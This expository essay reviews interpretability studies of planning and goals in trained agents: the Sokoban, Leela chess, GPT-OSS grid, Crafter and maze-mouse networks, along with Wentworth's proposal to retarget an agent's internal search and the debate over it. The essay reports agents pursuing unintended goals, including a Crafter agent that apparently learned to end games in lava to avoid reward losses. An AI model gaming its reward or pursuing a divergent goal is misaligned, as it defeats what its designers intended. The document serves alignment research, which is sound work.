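*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another agent of this design. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers could read the plan straight from some of these channels, without a probe. If the agent is going to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two.

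They classed 59 of the 96 channels as *path channels*, which hold such plans. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover about ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan to push one box to the right from a square soon and another box down from the same square later.

The channels change through *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how each square's activation depends on those of its neighbours. Leaving out many details, the activation $R(x)$ of a "right" channel at position $x$ along a row becomes

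$$R'(x) \approx f\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) + \text{input from walls, boxes and targets},$$

where $f$ and $b$ are positive weights. The $f$ term extends a plan forward: a box pushed right from $x-1$ lands on $x$, from where the agent can push it right again. The $b$ term extends a plan backward, since a box that has to leave $x+1$ can get there from $x$. The kernels therefore contain part of the game's dynamics, the change of position that each push causes. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so a path goes straight on where it can.

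Walls contribute negative numbers, which stop a path from growing through a wall and also travel back along the path through the same weights that extended it. If two directions compete at a square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

In one level, a path growing backward from the target came to a square where it could continue up or turn left. The weights for going straight were larger, so the path went up. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The activation there became strongly negative, and the negative values spread back along the path to the fork. This weakened the upward branch enough for the left branch to grow and meet the path coming from the box, which completed the agent's route.

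Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by making the negative values at the second wall positive. The network no longer pruned the bad branch, and its plan ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones, where negative values also serve other purposes. The edit's effect resembles a mistaken belief, because the plan still leads from the box to the target but crosses a wall as if it were open floor.

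Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The path channels' greater number doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing 37 of them chosen at random still lowered the share by 41.3%. Editing the box channels made the agent take a different move chosen by the researchers 86.3% of the time, while edits based on probes had worked 82.5% of the time. The gap was larger for edits to the agent's own movements, where editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. According to the researchers, the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

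Their description leaves 21 channels unlabeled and doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. But Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more agents that they trained separately.

#### Diagnosing a failure from the inside

Knowing the mechanism helped explain why the agent, which trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, could solve a certain zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15 but no larger. The activations in the channels faded as the plan grew longer, so the path from the box and the path from the target never met. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the agent solved the level at sizes up to 25 by 25. The failure was capability misgeneralization, and explaining it requires neither a false belief about the board nor a divergent goal, although from outside, an agent that leaves a box short of the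 target might seem not to care about the target.

It is less clear whether the circuit contains a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues present the agent as an example of a trained network that is itself an optimizer, as described in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and they compare the path activations to an internal estimate of value. The agent lost 0.1 points of reward for every step, but the activations don't represent the length of a route. The network usually takes the shortest route only because that route connects first.

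Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to complete. It chose the longer route. They conclude that it values a plan that is quick to finish over one that is short. However, the network could also have misjudged which route was shorter. In normal play the shorter route connects first, so the network may in effect judge length by this order, and the half-built routes would then have misled it. The network uses the same set of numbers to hold its plan, predict its moves and choose between routes, so there is no separate objective to read.

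The targets have their own channels, and the backward paths start from them. This doesn't settle whether editing those channels would give the planner a new goal or only a false belief about where the targets are.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines its network with a search program, but the network can choose a move without search in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers future moves during that pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network could solve but a weaker network couldn't.

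In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight doesn't move to h4.

Jenner and colleagues made a small edit to each puzzle, such as adding a piece, that changed the best move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had the largest effect in the tenth layer, where on average it would lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, would on average lower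 it only to about 37%.

A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues also found components that follow the movements of particular pieces, passing information only between squares that are, for example, a knight's move apart. In 60% of puzzles, blocking the components for the piece that makes the third move greatly reduced the network's preference for the right first move. Leela's network therefore contains plans and some of the dynamics of chess. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

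#### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They read off the move that each layer would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 hard puzzles, some middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead still seemed to be working in these puzzles. Probes could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and disrupting the look-ahead lowered the probability of the right first move.

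Leela's network has a second output that forecasts the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues compared its forecast after the winning move with its forecast after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the forecast was more favorable after the winning move.

Finding the right fact inside an agent can lead to a wrong diagnosis of its behavior. Leela's network computes the winning move in a part known to affect its play, yet it plays something else. The same pattern in the delivery robot would support the divergent-goal explanation, but it would be odd to conclude that Leela's network doesn't aim to win.

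Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network replaced them with quiet moves in 68.3% of cases. Its late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Pushing the activations against this preference recovered 71.7% of the winning moves. The training target isn't at fault. It comes from the search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its search went to the winning move.

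The evidence that caution is the cause is weaker than the evidence for the look-ahead. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push also led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than remove an obstacle to a finished solution. Puzzles are designed to reward bold moves, so any push towards boldness should help somewhat. Even if caution is the cause, it could be a belief that quiet moves usually turn out better or a preference for quiet positions. Either would have served the network well in ordinary games.

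### Do wrong moves make sense on the agent's own map?

The most direct test of the mistaken-belief explanation is to decode what an agent believes and check whether its wrong actions would be right if those beliefs were true. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text picture of a grid showing walls, its position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing before each move. It chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, which were 7 by 7, and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids.

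Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to take these activations and a square's coordinates and classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. Classifying every square this way produced a decoded map. On 11 by 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly. The maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of the right position, but they missed many walls.

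They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were among these best moves, as the mistaken-belief explanation predicts, and Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate representations. In the mazes with the most walls, where the model made the most mistakes, the figure was only 37.4%.

But some errors would fit the decoded map by chance. Suppose the goal is directly to the right of the agent, so only moving right is best, and the agent moves up. If the probe places the goal one row too high, moving up also becomes a best move. The error then looks sensible even if the model had the goal in the right place and the probe was wrong. Arghal and colleagues give no figure for how often this would happen. One could estimate it by shifting the agent and the goal at random by similar distances and counting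 how many wrong moves fit the shifted maps.

Other results make it doubtful that the model was acting on the decoded map. If it was, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid. But averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of its moves were best on the true grid and 82.5% were best on the decoded map. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 61.1% to 86.6%, depending on grid size, were right on the true grid, so the model evidently had information that the probe missed.

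Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from forcing the probe to choose a single square for the agent and a single square for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the model's moves fit the decoded maps better than they fit the true grid. The better fit is hard to interpret, because every extra candidate lets more moves count as correct.

The interventions don't settle the matter either. Copying activations one layer at a time from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, at the tokens that spell out the grid or just before the answer. The model can look back at the grid while it reasons, so it may not depend on the map that the probe found before the reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

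The study therefore finds facts inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model acts on them in the form the probe recovered. It also finds traces of plans. A decoder correctly predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The prompt set the model's goal, but the model may have had others. In a version of the task where keys open doors, Arghal and colleagues put a key in the grid but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. Getting the key may have been a goal in itself, or the model may have assumed that there was a door somewhere. A probe trained to detect doors could help distinguish these explanations. A mistaken belief would be the better explanation if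 the probe detected a door on the way to the goal in the runs where the model went for the key, but not in the others.

### What a value function has learned

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) looks for a world model in an agent's value function, or critic, which estimates future reward. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It gets one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health rises or falls.

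Naderi and colleagues edited the critic's input and watched its estimate, instead of decoding activations. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so they made four versions of moments just before the agent collected its first diamond, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. A critic that merely associates diamonds with reward would give a high estimate whenever a diamond was present. The estimate was highest with both the diamond and the pickaxe in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Similar tests showed that the critic distinguishes ripe plants from unripe ones, and that it usually values nearby water most when the agent is thirsty and in poor health.

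These results show that the critic has learned some of the game's rules, which are part of its dynamics, but not that it predicts what happens next. It could have learned only that a diamond and a pickaxe together mean a point is coming soon. Its estimates also combine what it expects to happen with how much reward that brings, so they can't separate a belief from a value. Like the critic in CoinRun, this one doesn't choose the agent's actions.

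The critic relies heavily on the agent's inventory. The agent has no memory, so what it carries is its best clue to which points it has already earned. Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late moments in the same game. In 89.1% of games, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate at both moments. The critic may therefore underestimate how much an agent with a full inventory still has to gain.

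This matters for explaining why the agent died by walking into lava in 69% of games. It might not have recognised the lava, or it might have learned to end the game, which the reward gave it a reason to do. The agent loses 0.1 points as soon as it loses health, and regaining that health ten steps later is worth only about 0.09, because later rewards count for less. Once there is nothing left to collect, the agent can only lose points by playing on, whereas walking into lava ends the game without a penalty.

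Naderi and colleagues favour this explanation. Just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's estimate was negative in 71.8%. An agent that couldn't recognise lava should also walk into it when well supplied. The 99.2% would be more informative if compared with how often supplies were as low at other moments late in an episode. When they trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it no longer walked into lava, and it collected diamonds more often.

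Penalising death has the same weakness as adding coins in new places to CoinRun, because it gives the agent a stronger reason both to avoid lava and to learn what lava looks like. The original agent had not always run out of things to collect, since 64.2% of the games in which it never found a diamond also ended in lava. It may have been right about what the lava would do but wrong about how much reward was left, perhaps because its inventory was full. To check whether it recognises lava, researchers could place some on its shortest path early in a game, when it is healthy, well fed and has most of its points still to earn. If it walks around the lava, its later deaths are not due to a failure to recognise it.

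## The proposal to find an agent's internal search and give it a new target

If an agent kept its goal in one identifiable place, engineers could read it and replace it if it was wrong. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes doing this to trained networks, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". *Retargeting* means editing a network so that it uses the same planning machinery to pursue a different goal.

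The proposal has three steps:

1. Find the network's own concept of whatever the AI should pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the process inside the network that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that achieve the chosen concept.

Engineers would look in the house-seeking robot's network for the pattern of activations that represents a customer having her parcel. They would then find the planner, see that its target was the Elm Street house, and connect the planner to the customer pattern instead. The robot would keep its map and driving skills.

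The same edit would not fix the misinformed robot. Its planner already has the right target, so the robot would keep driving to Elm Street until someone corrected the address. But the second step would help with both robots, because engineers who could read the planner's target would know which fault they were dealing with.

### What has to be true of the network

Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is some version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that very different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. If so, the AI probably has a concept close to something its designers want. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) illustrates the hypothesis with a gas in a box. Uncertainty about the molecules grows with every collision, until almost nothing helps predict the gas except its total energy, the number of molecules and the size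 of the box. A person and a far more intelligent machine would both have to describe the gas in those terms.

The second assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggested it might. The search has to accept different targets, because the proposal works by replacing its target.

The proposal also needs the agent's goal to be separate from its beliefs, as in Carlsmith's "clean" agent, because otherwise overwriting the robot's target could also change its beliefs about the town. The goal slot can't be wholly independent of the world model, though, because the planner has to check predicted outcomes against the target, which must therefore be in the world model's terms. An ideal slot would hold a pointer to one of the world model's concepts, and engineers could move the pointer without changing the concept.

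### What retargeting would solve

Researchers often divide the problem of giving an AI the right goal into two parts. *Outer alignment* means choosing a good target, and *inner alignment* means making sure the trained network pursues it. Wentworth claims that retargeting would eliminate the inner problem, since engineers would set the target directly instead of hoping training had produced it. In Wentworth's view, many other schemes only move that difficulty from one part of the plan to another.

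The proposal would still leave the outer alignment problem of choosing the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and would prefer a target that fails gracefully. Engineers might also have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search was only partly formed, to prevent a badly aimed AI from emerging before they retargeted it.

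Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing the target in the AI's internal language than finding a ready-made concept there, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". According to *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), the main question in choosing a target is which candidates the AI's internal language can express naturally. Only experiments can answer it.

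Wentworth defends the two assumptions by arguing that if either is false, many rival schemes have serious problems too, and the AI may not be very dangerous anyway. The second argument is weaker because it assumes that an AI needs a retargetable search to be dangerous, which critics of the proposal tend to doubt.

### A search through a maze

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding routes, and it shows which parts of a search depend on the goal. Suppose a mouse uses it to plan a path to some cheese. The algorithm needs a goal, which is the square with the cheese, and a map of the open squares. It also needs a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far any square is from the goal. It gives each square $n$ that it has reached a score,

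$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is the heuristic's estimate of the distance still to go. A* picks the square with the lowest score, adds its open neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it picks the square with the cheese. If the heuristic never overestimates, the path it finds is as short as possible.

Say the heuristic is the straight-line distance to the cheese. The algorithm has reached square A in four steps and square B in three. The cheese is three columns and four rows from A, so the estimate for A is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. B is six columns and eight rows away, which gives 10. Then someone moves the cheese to the other side of B.

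| Square | Steps so far | Distance to first cheese | Score | Distance to moved cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

A* continues from A when the cheese is in its first position and from B when it is in the second, although the map is the same. The heuristic computes different values by the same rule, so changing one input, the goal, was enough to retarget the whole search.

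The designers could instead have stored a table of every square's exact walking distance to the first cheese. This table is a better guide than straight-line distance because it accounts for walls, but once the cheese moves, it steers the search towards the old position. A* would still find the cheese eventually, but it might examine most of the maze first. A mouse that had to act after a short search could well set off for the old position, and an observer would think the engineers had failed to change its goal.

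#### Heuristics that work for many goals

Wentworth's follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), explains how a search could produce its own reusable heuristics through *relaxation*. Given a problem with many constraints, the search ignores most of them, solves the easier problem that is left, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, the constraints are the walls. Without them, the shortest route to any goal is a straight line, and its length is the heuristic in the table above.

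Planning a trip to the grocery shop can work the same way. Someone with a full calendar might first look for a free hour, ignoring everything else. Then they would check that the shop is near wherever they will be at that time, and that they are going home afterwards so the frozen food doesn't melt. Looking for a free hour first would also help them plan a workout or a trip to the cinema, but it would be much less useful to someone with plenty of time.

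Wentworth concludes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. Walls, money, time and the laws of physics constrain almost anything an agent might try to do, so a heuristic that comes from relaxing those constraints should still work when the agent's target changes.

### Why training might favour a general-purpose search

Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well at it. The process can break a problem into parts instead of listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which would be too slow for most real problems. For example, a planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for routes to places on the way, such as Sacramento. This is the same kind of problem with a different endpoint, so the planner can call itself with a new target.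 A search that works this way has to be retargetable.

Wentworth also argues that training favours compact solutions. The fewer of a network's weights a solution depends on, the more weights can vary freely without spoiling it, so more of the possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. If the training tasks are varied, one search that handles all of them takes up less of the network than a separate trick for each. Thane Ruthenis suggested another reason to expect search, which is that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they can't have memorised a response. Wentworth accepted that the post had missed this.

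Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for internal search, found the argument from relaxation strong and moved substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks. But Vendrov rejected the argument from compactness. Training commonly penalises large weights, and a network with small weights need not have a short description. Vendrov added that if training found compact solutions, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that if half of the directions in which the weights can vary make no difference, that already leaves a lot of freedom, and that these directions may not line up with individual weights that someone could delete.

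Vendrov also thought that the argument from self-calling search applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. The Sokoban planner is recurrent, and researchers found planning machinery in it but no separate objective that an engineer could overwrite. Most language models are not recurrent, but they can repeat a step many times by writing out their reasoning and reading it back, so his objection is weaker for models that reason at length.

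### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher and the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, debated the proposal with Wentworth in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah called it an interesting baseline but preferred some of the more complicated schemes, because they don't assume that the model performs a retargetable search and they still work to some extent with poor interpretability tools. He thought the assumption would probably be false of the systems that matter.

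Shah illustrated the second advantage with debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. A debater who could show only that certain neurons were active might still point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Such partial evidence isn't enough for retargeting, since engineers need to find both the search and the concept before they can connect them. Wentworth agreed that these two points were the cruxes.

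Another commenter thought partial success would still be valuable. If engineers could detect a search and read its target but not safely edit it, they could restart training with different settings and check the target again as soon as a search emerged. Reading the target would be enough to tell a divergent goal from a mistaken belief. This is less demanding than Wentworth's proposal, but still difficult. *Searching for Search* (2022) warns that the range of possible search algorithms is much larger than the familiar examples suggest, and that researchers don't really know what would count as search inside a network.

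#### Most of the work may happen elsewhere

Shah gave any specific claim about how intelligence works a low prior probability, and saw only weak reasons to raise it for this one. Shah also argued that search is inefficient. A model that can do $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in coming up with those plans, and changing how the model chooses between them may achieve little. For example, if all ten of the delivery robot's candidate routes end in Elm Street, giving it a new target won't get it to Mill Lane.

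Wentworth replied that Shah was describing brute-force search, and that A* and relaxation show how a search can be both efficient and general. Shah thought A* supported the objection, because retargeting it requires changing both the goal and the heuristic, and heuristics are very specific to the goal. A more powerful system would presumably need even more specialised ones. Wentworth answered that relaxation generates heuristics automatically for many goals.

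The researcher Mark Xu made the same objection using Stockfish, a leading chess program, as an example. Stockfish combines a search that can be given a new target with heuristics that only help it win. Suppose someone wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win would be no use, and someone would probably have to recompute its entire table of endgames. Likewise, an AI might have a concept of human values and still be bad at estimating how its actions affect them in the long run, because it never had to learn that.

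Stockfish is a hard case for the idea that an agent's beliefs can be cleanly separated from its goals. An endgame table consists of facts, such as that White can force a win from a certain position. The designers included these facts only because they wanted the program to win. If Stockfish were given another goal, the facts would still be true, but very few would be useful, and the program would need others.

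Some commenters accepted Xu's point about specialised programs but said it didn't apply to the AIs they were worried about, which would have to be good at unfamiliar tasks. One thought that retargeted AIs would pursue human values inefficiently but "well enough to save the day", if engineers could retarget all the relevant ones. Xu expected the loss of efficiency to matter even under moderate competition, and compared it to the gap between older machine learning methods and the ones that replaced them.

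#### Which part chooses the target?

Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. In the first, the whole AI is an A* search with a single fixed goal. Training would then favor heuristics specific to that goal, which would be useless for any other. In the second, A* is a subroutine. Another part of the AI chooses a useful subgoal, passes it to the subroutine and carries out the plan that comes back. Retargeting the subroutine would not change the part that chooses the subgoals, which is the part that matters.

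Wentworth had something like the subroutine in mind, but expected the search to choose many of the subgoals by calling itself. Shah expected that engineers couldn't retarget an adult human in this way, even if they fully understood the brain and could edit it. Wentworth thought they basically could, because people already take on very varied tasks when asked. Wentworth's example was a person whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth conceded that most people act out of habit most of the time, and that a person with one hard-wired target would be quite unlike a normal human.

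But something in a person decides which task to take on next, and Shah asked whether the plan was to cut that part out and put a fixed concept in its place. If that didn't cripple the AI, Shah asked, why wouldn't training have done the same with a fixed concept of reward? Wentworth answered that engineers should change only the "outermost call", meaning the search that starts all the others. In the delivery robot, the outermost search looks for a way to get the customer her parcel. It calls a second search for a way to reach her street, which may call a third for a way through a locked gate. If engineers gave all three the target of delivering the parcel, the third search would return a plan for the whole delivery instead of just a way through the gate.

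Shah accepted that a trained network could work like this and saw no very strong reason why retargeting its search would fail, but expected more problems to appear once someone filled in the details. The main thing Shah hadn't considered was the search that calls itself. Shah still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role. Shah took the same view in a later discussion, after OpenAI had released models that reason at length before answering. Anyone can redirect those models by changing the prompt, but Shah doubted that this meant they contained an explicit goal that engineers could find and replace.

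Engineers would also have to trace the calls back to the outermost search to tell a mistaken belief from a divergent goal. Suppose they find a search inside the robot whose target is the Elm Street house. If it is the outermost search, the robot has a divergent goal. If a search for ways to reach the customer called it, the house is only a subgoal, and the robot chose it because it has the wrong address.

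### Pointing at a vague concept

Even with a perfect slot for the goal, engineers would have to put the right goal into it. A network's concepts only need to be as precise as its training required. The delivery robot may represent "the customer has her parcel" as little more than a parcel lying inside a door with her name on it. That was accurate enough in training, but a planner pursuing this concept could also satisfy it by moving her nameplate to the depot door. Concepts may also change as the robot learns. When it first meets a customer with two homes, "the customer's address" could come to mean either one, and the original edit doesn't determine which.

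In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth argues that an approximate concept is good enough if it is approximate *everywhere*. Let $U(x)$ be how good an outcome $x$ really is and $V(x)$ how good it is according to the concept, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x_V$ is the outcome that scores best on $V$ and $x_U$ is the one that is really best, then

$$U(x_V)\;\ge\;V(x_V)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V(x_U)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(x_U)-2\varepsilon.$$

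If the concept is off by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the result is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however hard the planner optimises. The result can be much worse if the concept is badly wrong in some region, because a strong search tends to find such regions. Soviet planners, for example, judged a nail factory by the number of nails and got huge numbers of useless tacks. Similarly, the moved nameplate scores as a perfect delivery under the concept, although the customer gets nothing.

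Wentworth's evidence that robust definitions are possible comes from information theory. An engineer who wants a device not to leak secrets by radio might make sure the signal has zero correlation with the device's internal activity, but a clever eavesdropper could still recover something with more complicated statistics. If the signal has zero *mutual information* with that activity, no eavesdropper can learn anything about it from the signal. This shows that some everyday ideas have definitions that hold up however hard someone tries to exploit them. It is much less clear that "what the user intends" has such a definition.

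Wentworth does not think current editing tools can do this. *The Plan − 2023 Version* considers ROME, a technique that changes single facts in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by slightly adjusting the weights. The components that such methods pick out mix several concepts. Wentworth blames this on researchers deciding in advance what a network's units of meaning are instead of discovering them. Engineers also need an accurate way to express the human concepts being translated, so that when a tool labels a component "user intention", the label means what they think it means.

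Another commenter on the original proposal pointed out that an agent's intentions may be especially hard to find, since researchers can't trigger them just by showing the network the right picture. The commenter otherwise favoured the approach and noted that it doesn't require a search to emerge by accident during training. Programmers could build an agent with separate models for prediction and value, as in PlaNet, and set the value of chosen concepts by hand. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) suggests that people might write the search themselves and run it on a world model taken from a trained network. Either design would give engineers a place to insert the goal, but they would still need a concept to put there.

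### Wentworth's position at the end of 2025

*The Plan − 2025 Update*, published on 31 December 2025, still lists retargeting the search as the last step of Wentworth's plan. Wentworth describes the plan as typical of many possible plans, and works mainly on natural abstraction because most of the other plans would get stuck on that problem too. The main result so far is a theory of *natural latents*. Roughly, a natural latent is information that many parts of a system each carry and that accounts for everything those parts have in common. The energy of a gas in a box is an example, because it can be estimated from many different small regions of the box.

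This theory describes which concepts the world makes natural, but how a network stores them is much less clear. Wentworth lists several mathematical tools that might help and says that none of them addresses the core problem. By his own account, then, the first step of his 2022 proposal, finding the concept, remains unsolved.

Commenters on the update disagreed about both original assumptions. One thought that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work and may not be natural for an AI. If so, engineers would need an indirect target, such as what people would want after long reflection, and an AI is unlikely to form that concept unless someone teaches it.

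A second commenter called the idea of retargeting a search to human values nonsensical, because minds implement their values messily throughout, with no clean boundary between values and understanding. The commenter imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years, with everything they need to live, and asked whether a simple edit to their brain, made once at the start, could make them spend much of that time on one particular problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would ask themselves why they were working on it. Removing their ability to ask would probably ruin them as a mathematician, since mathematicians use the same habit of questioning to decide which smaller problems are worth trying. False memories of a promised reward might keep them going, but offering a real reward would be simpler.

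The best reply was that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and the plans they come up with are hardly worse than their usual ones. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely independent of the planner's own goals, at least for short periods, and that an edit might keep a mind planning for goals other than its own. The critic agreed about short periods, and thought that with enough research someone might get a person to work on a chosen problem for ten minutes, much as people sometimes do on a whim. After several hours of thought, the critic was also somewhat more hopeful about the island, though still doubtful.

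The two sides are partly talking about different things. Wentworth's argument about self-calling search predicts a planner that will briefly accept any target, and humans seem to have one. But the proposal also needs a single place that determines which targets the planner gets over years, and the fact that people readily plan for imaginary goals isn't evidence that such a place exists.

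## Attempts to find and change goals inside game-playing agents

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early, small-scale trial of Wentworth's proposal to find an agent's goal and replace it. The researchers looked for goals in one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. They believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy, and they could send the mouse to a new place by changing a single number. A reader soon asked whether that number was part of the mouse's goal or its picture of the maze.

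Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen of these networks, placing the cheese within a slightly larger region for each one. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the fifth, which was trained with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and receives an image of the whole maze at every step. In training, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every level, which it couldn't have done just by going to the top-right corner. But when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it by on the way to the corner.

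### When the mouse goes for the cheese

To find out what makes the difference, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. A statistical model given only three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner and close to the decision square, measured both along the maze's path and in a straight line.

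Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that plans its route, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take its influence as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The evidence is thin, because straight-line distance and walking distance mostly rise and fall together, and the model without straight-line distance was still right 81.7% of the time. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a clearer effect, since leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the corner, but in another it didn't make a two-square detour for cheese near its starting point.

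Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. A mouse whose only goal is cheese could behave the same way if it detects cheese poorly in places where cheese never appeared during training. Looking inside the network can help because it may reveal whether the network detects the cheese that the mouse passes by.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

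A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found eleven with high activations where the cheese is. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it. They studied channel 55 the most.

If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, swapping in their activations from another maze should often redirect the mouse when the cheese is in a different place in that maze, and should make no difference when it is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested both cases in 200 mazes. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

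The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location, and this shows up more on a second measure. Averaged over all the open squares in 30 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 0.88%. Swapping them in from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities by 1.26%, so about 70% of the effect remained when the location stayed the same. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60% with the cheese in the same place and 0.54% with it in a random place. Mini and colleagues found the result somewhat weaker than they expected, and suspect that they had picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general. The average also gives a shift in a dead end as much weight as an equal shift at the decision square, where it matters most.

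When the swapped activations marked a spot near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that spot. It usually ignored spots farther away, such as the bottom right, and went to the corner instead, just as it often ignores real cheese in such places.

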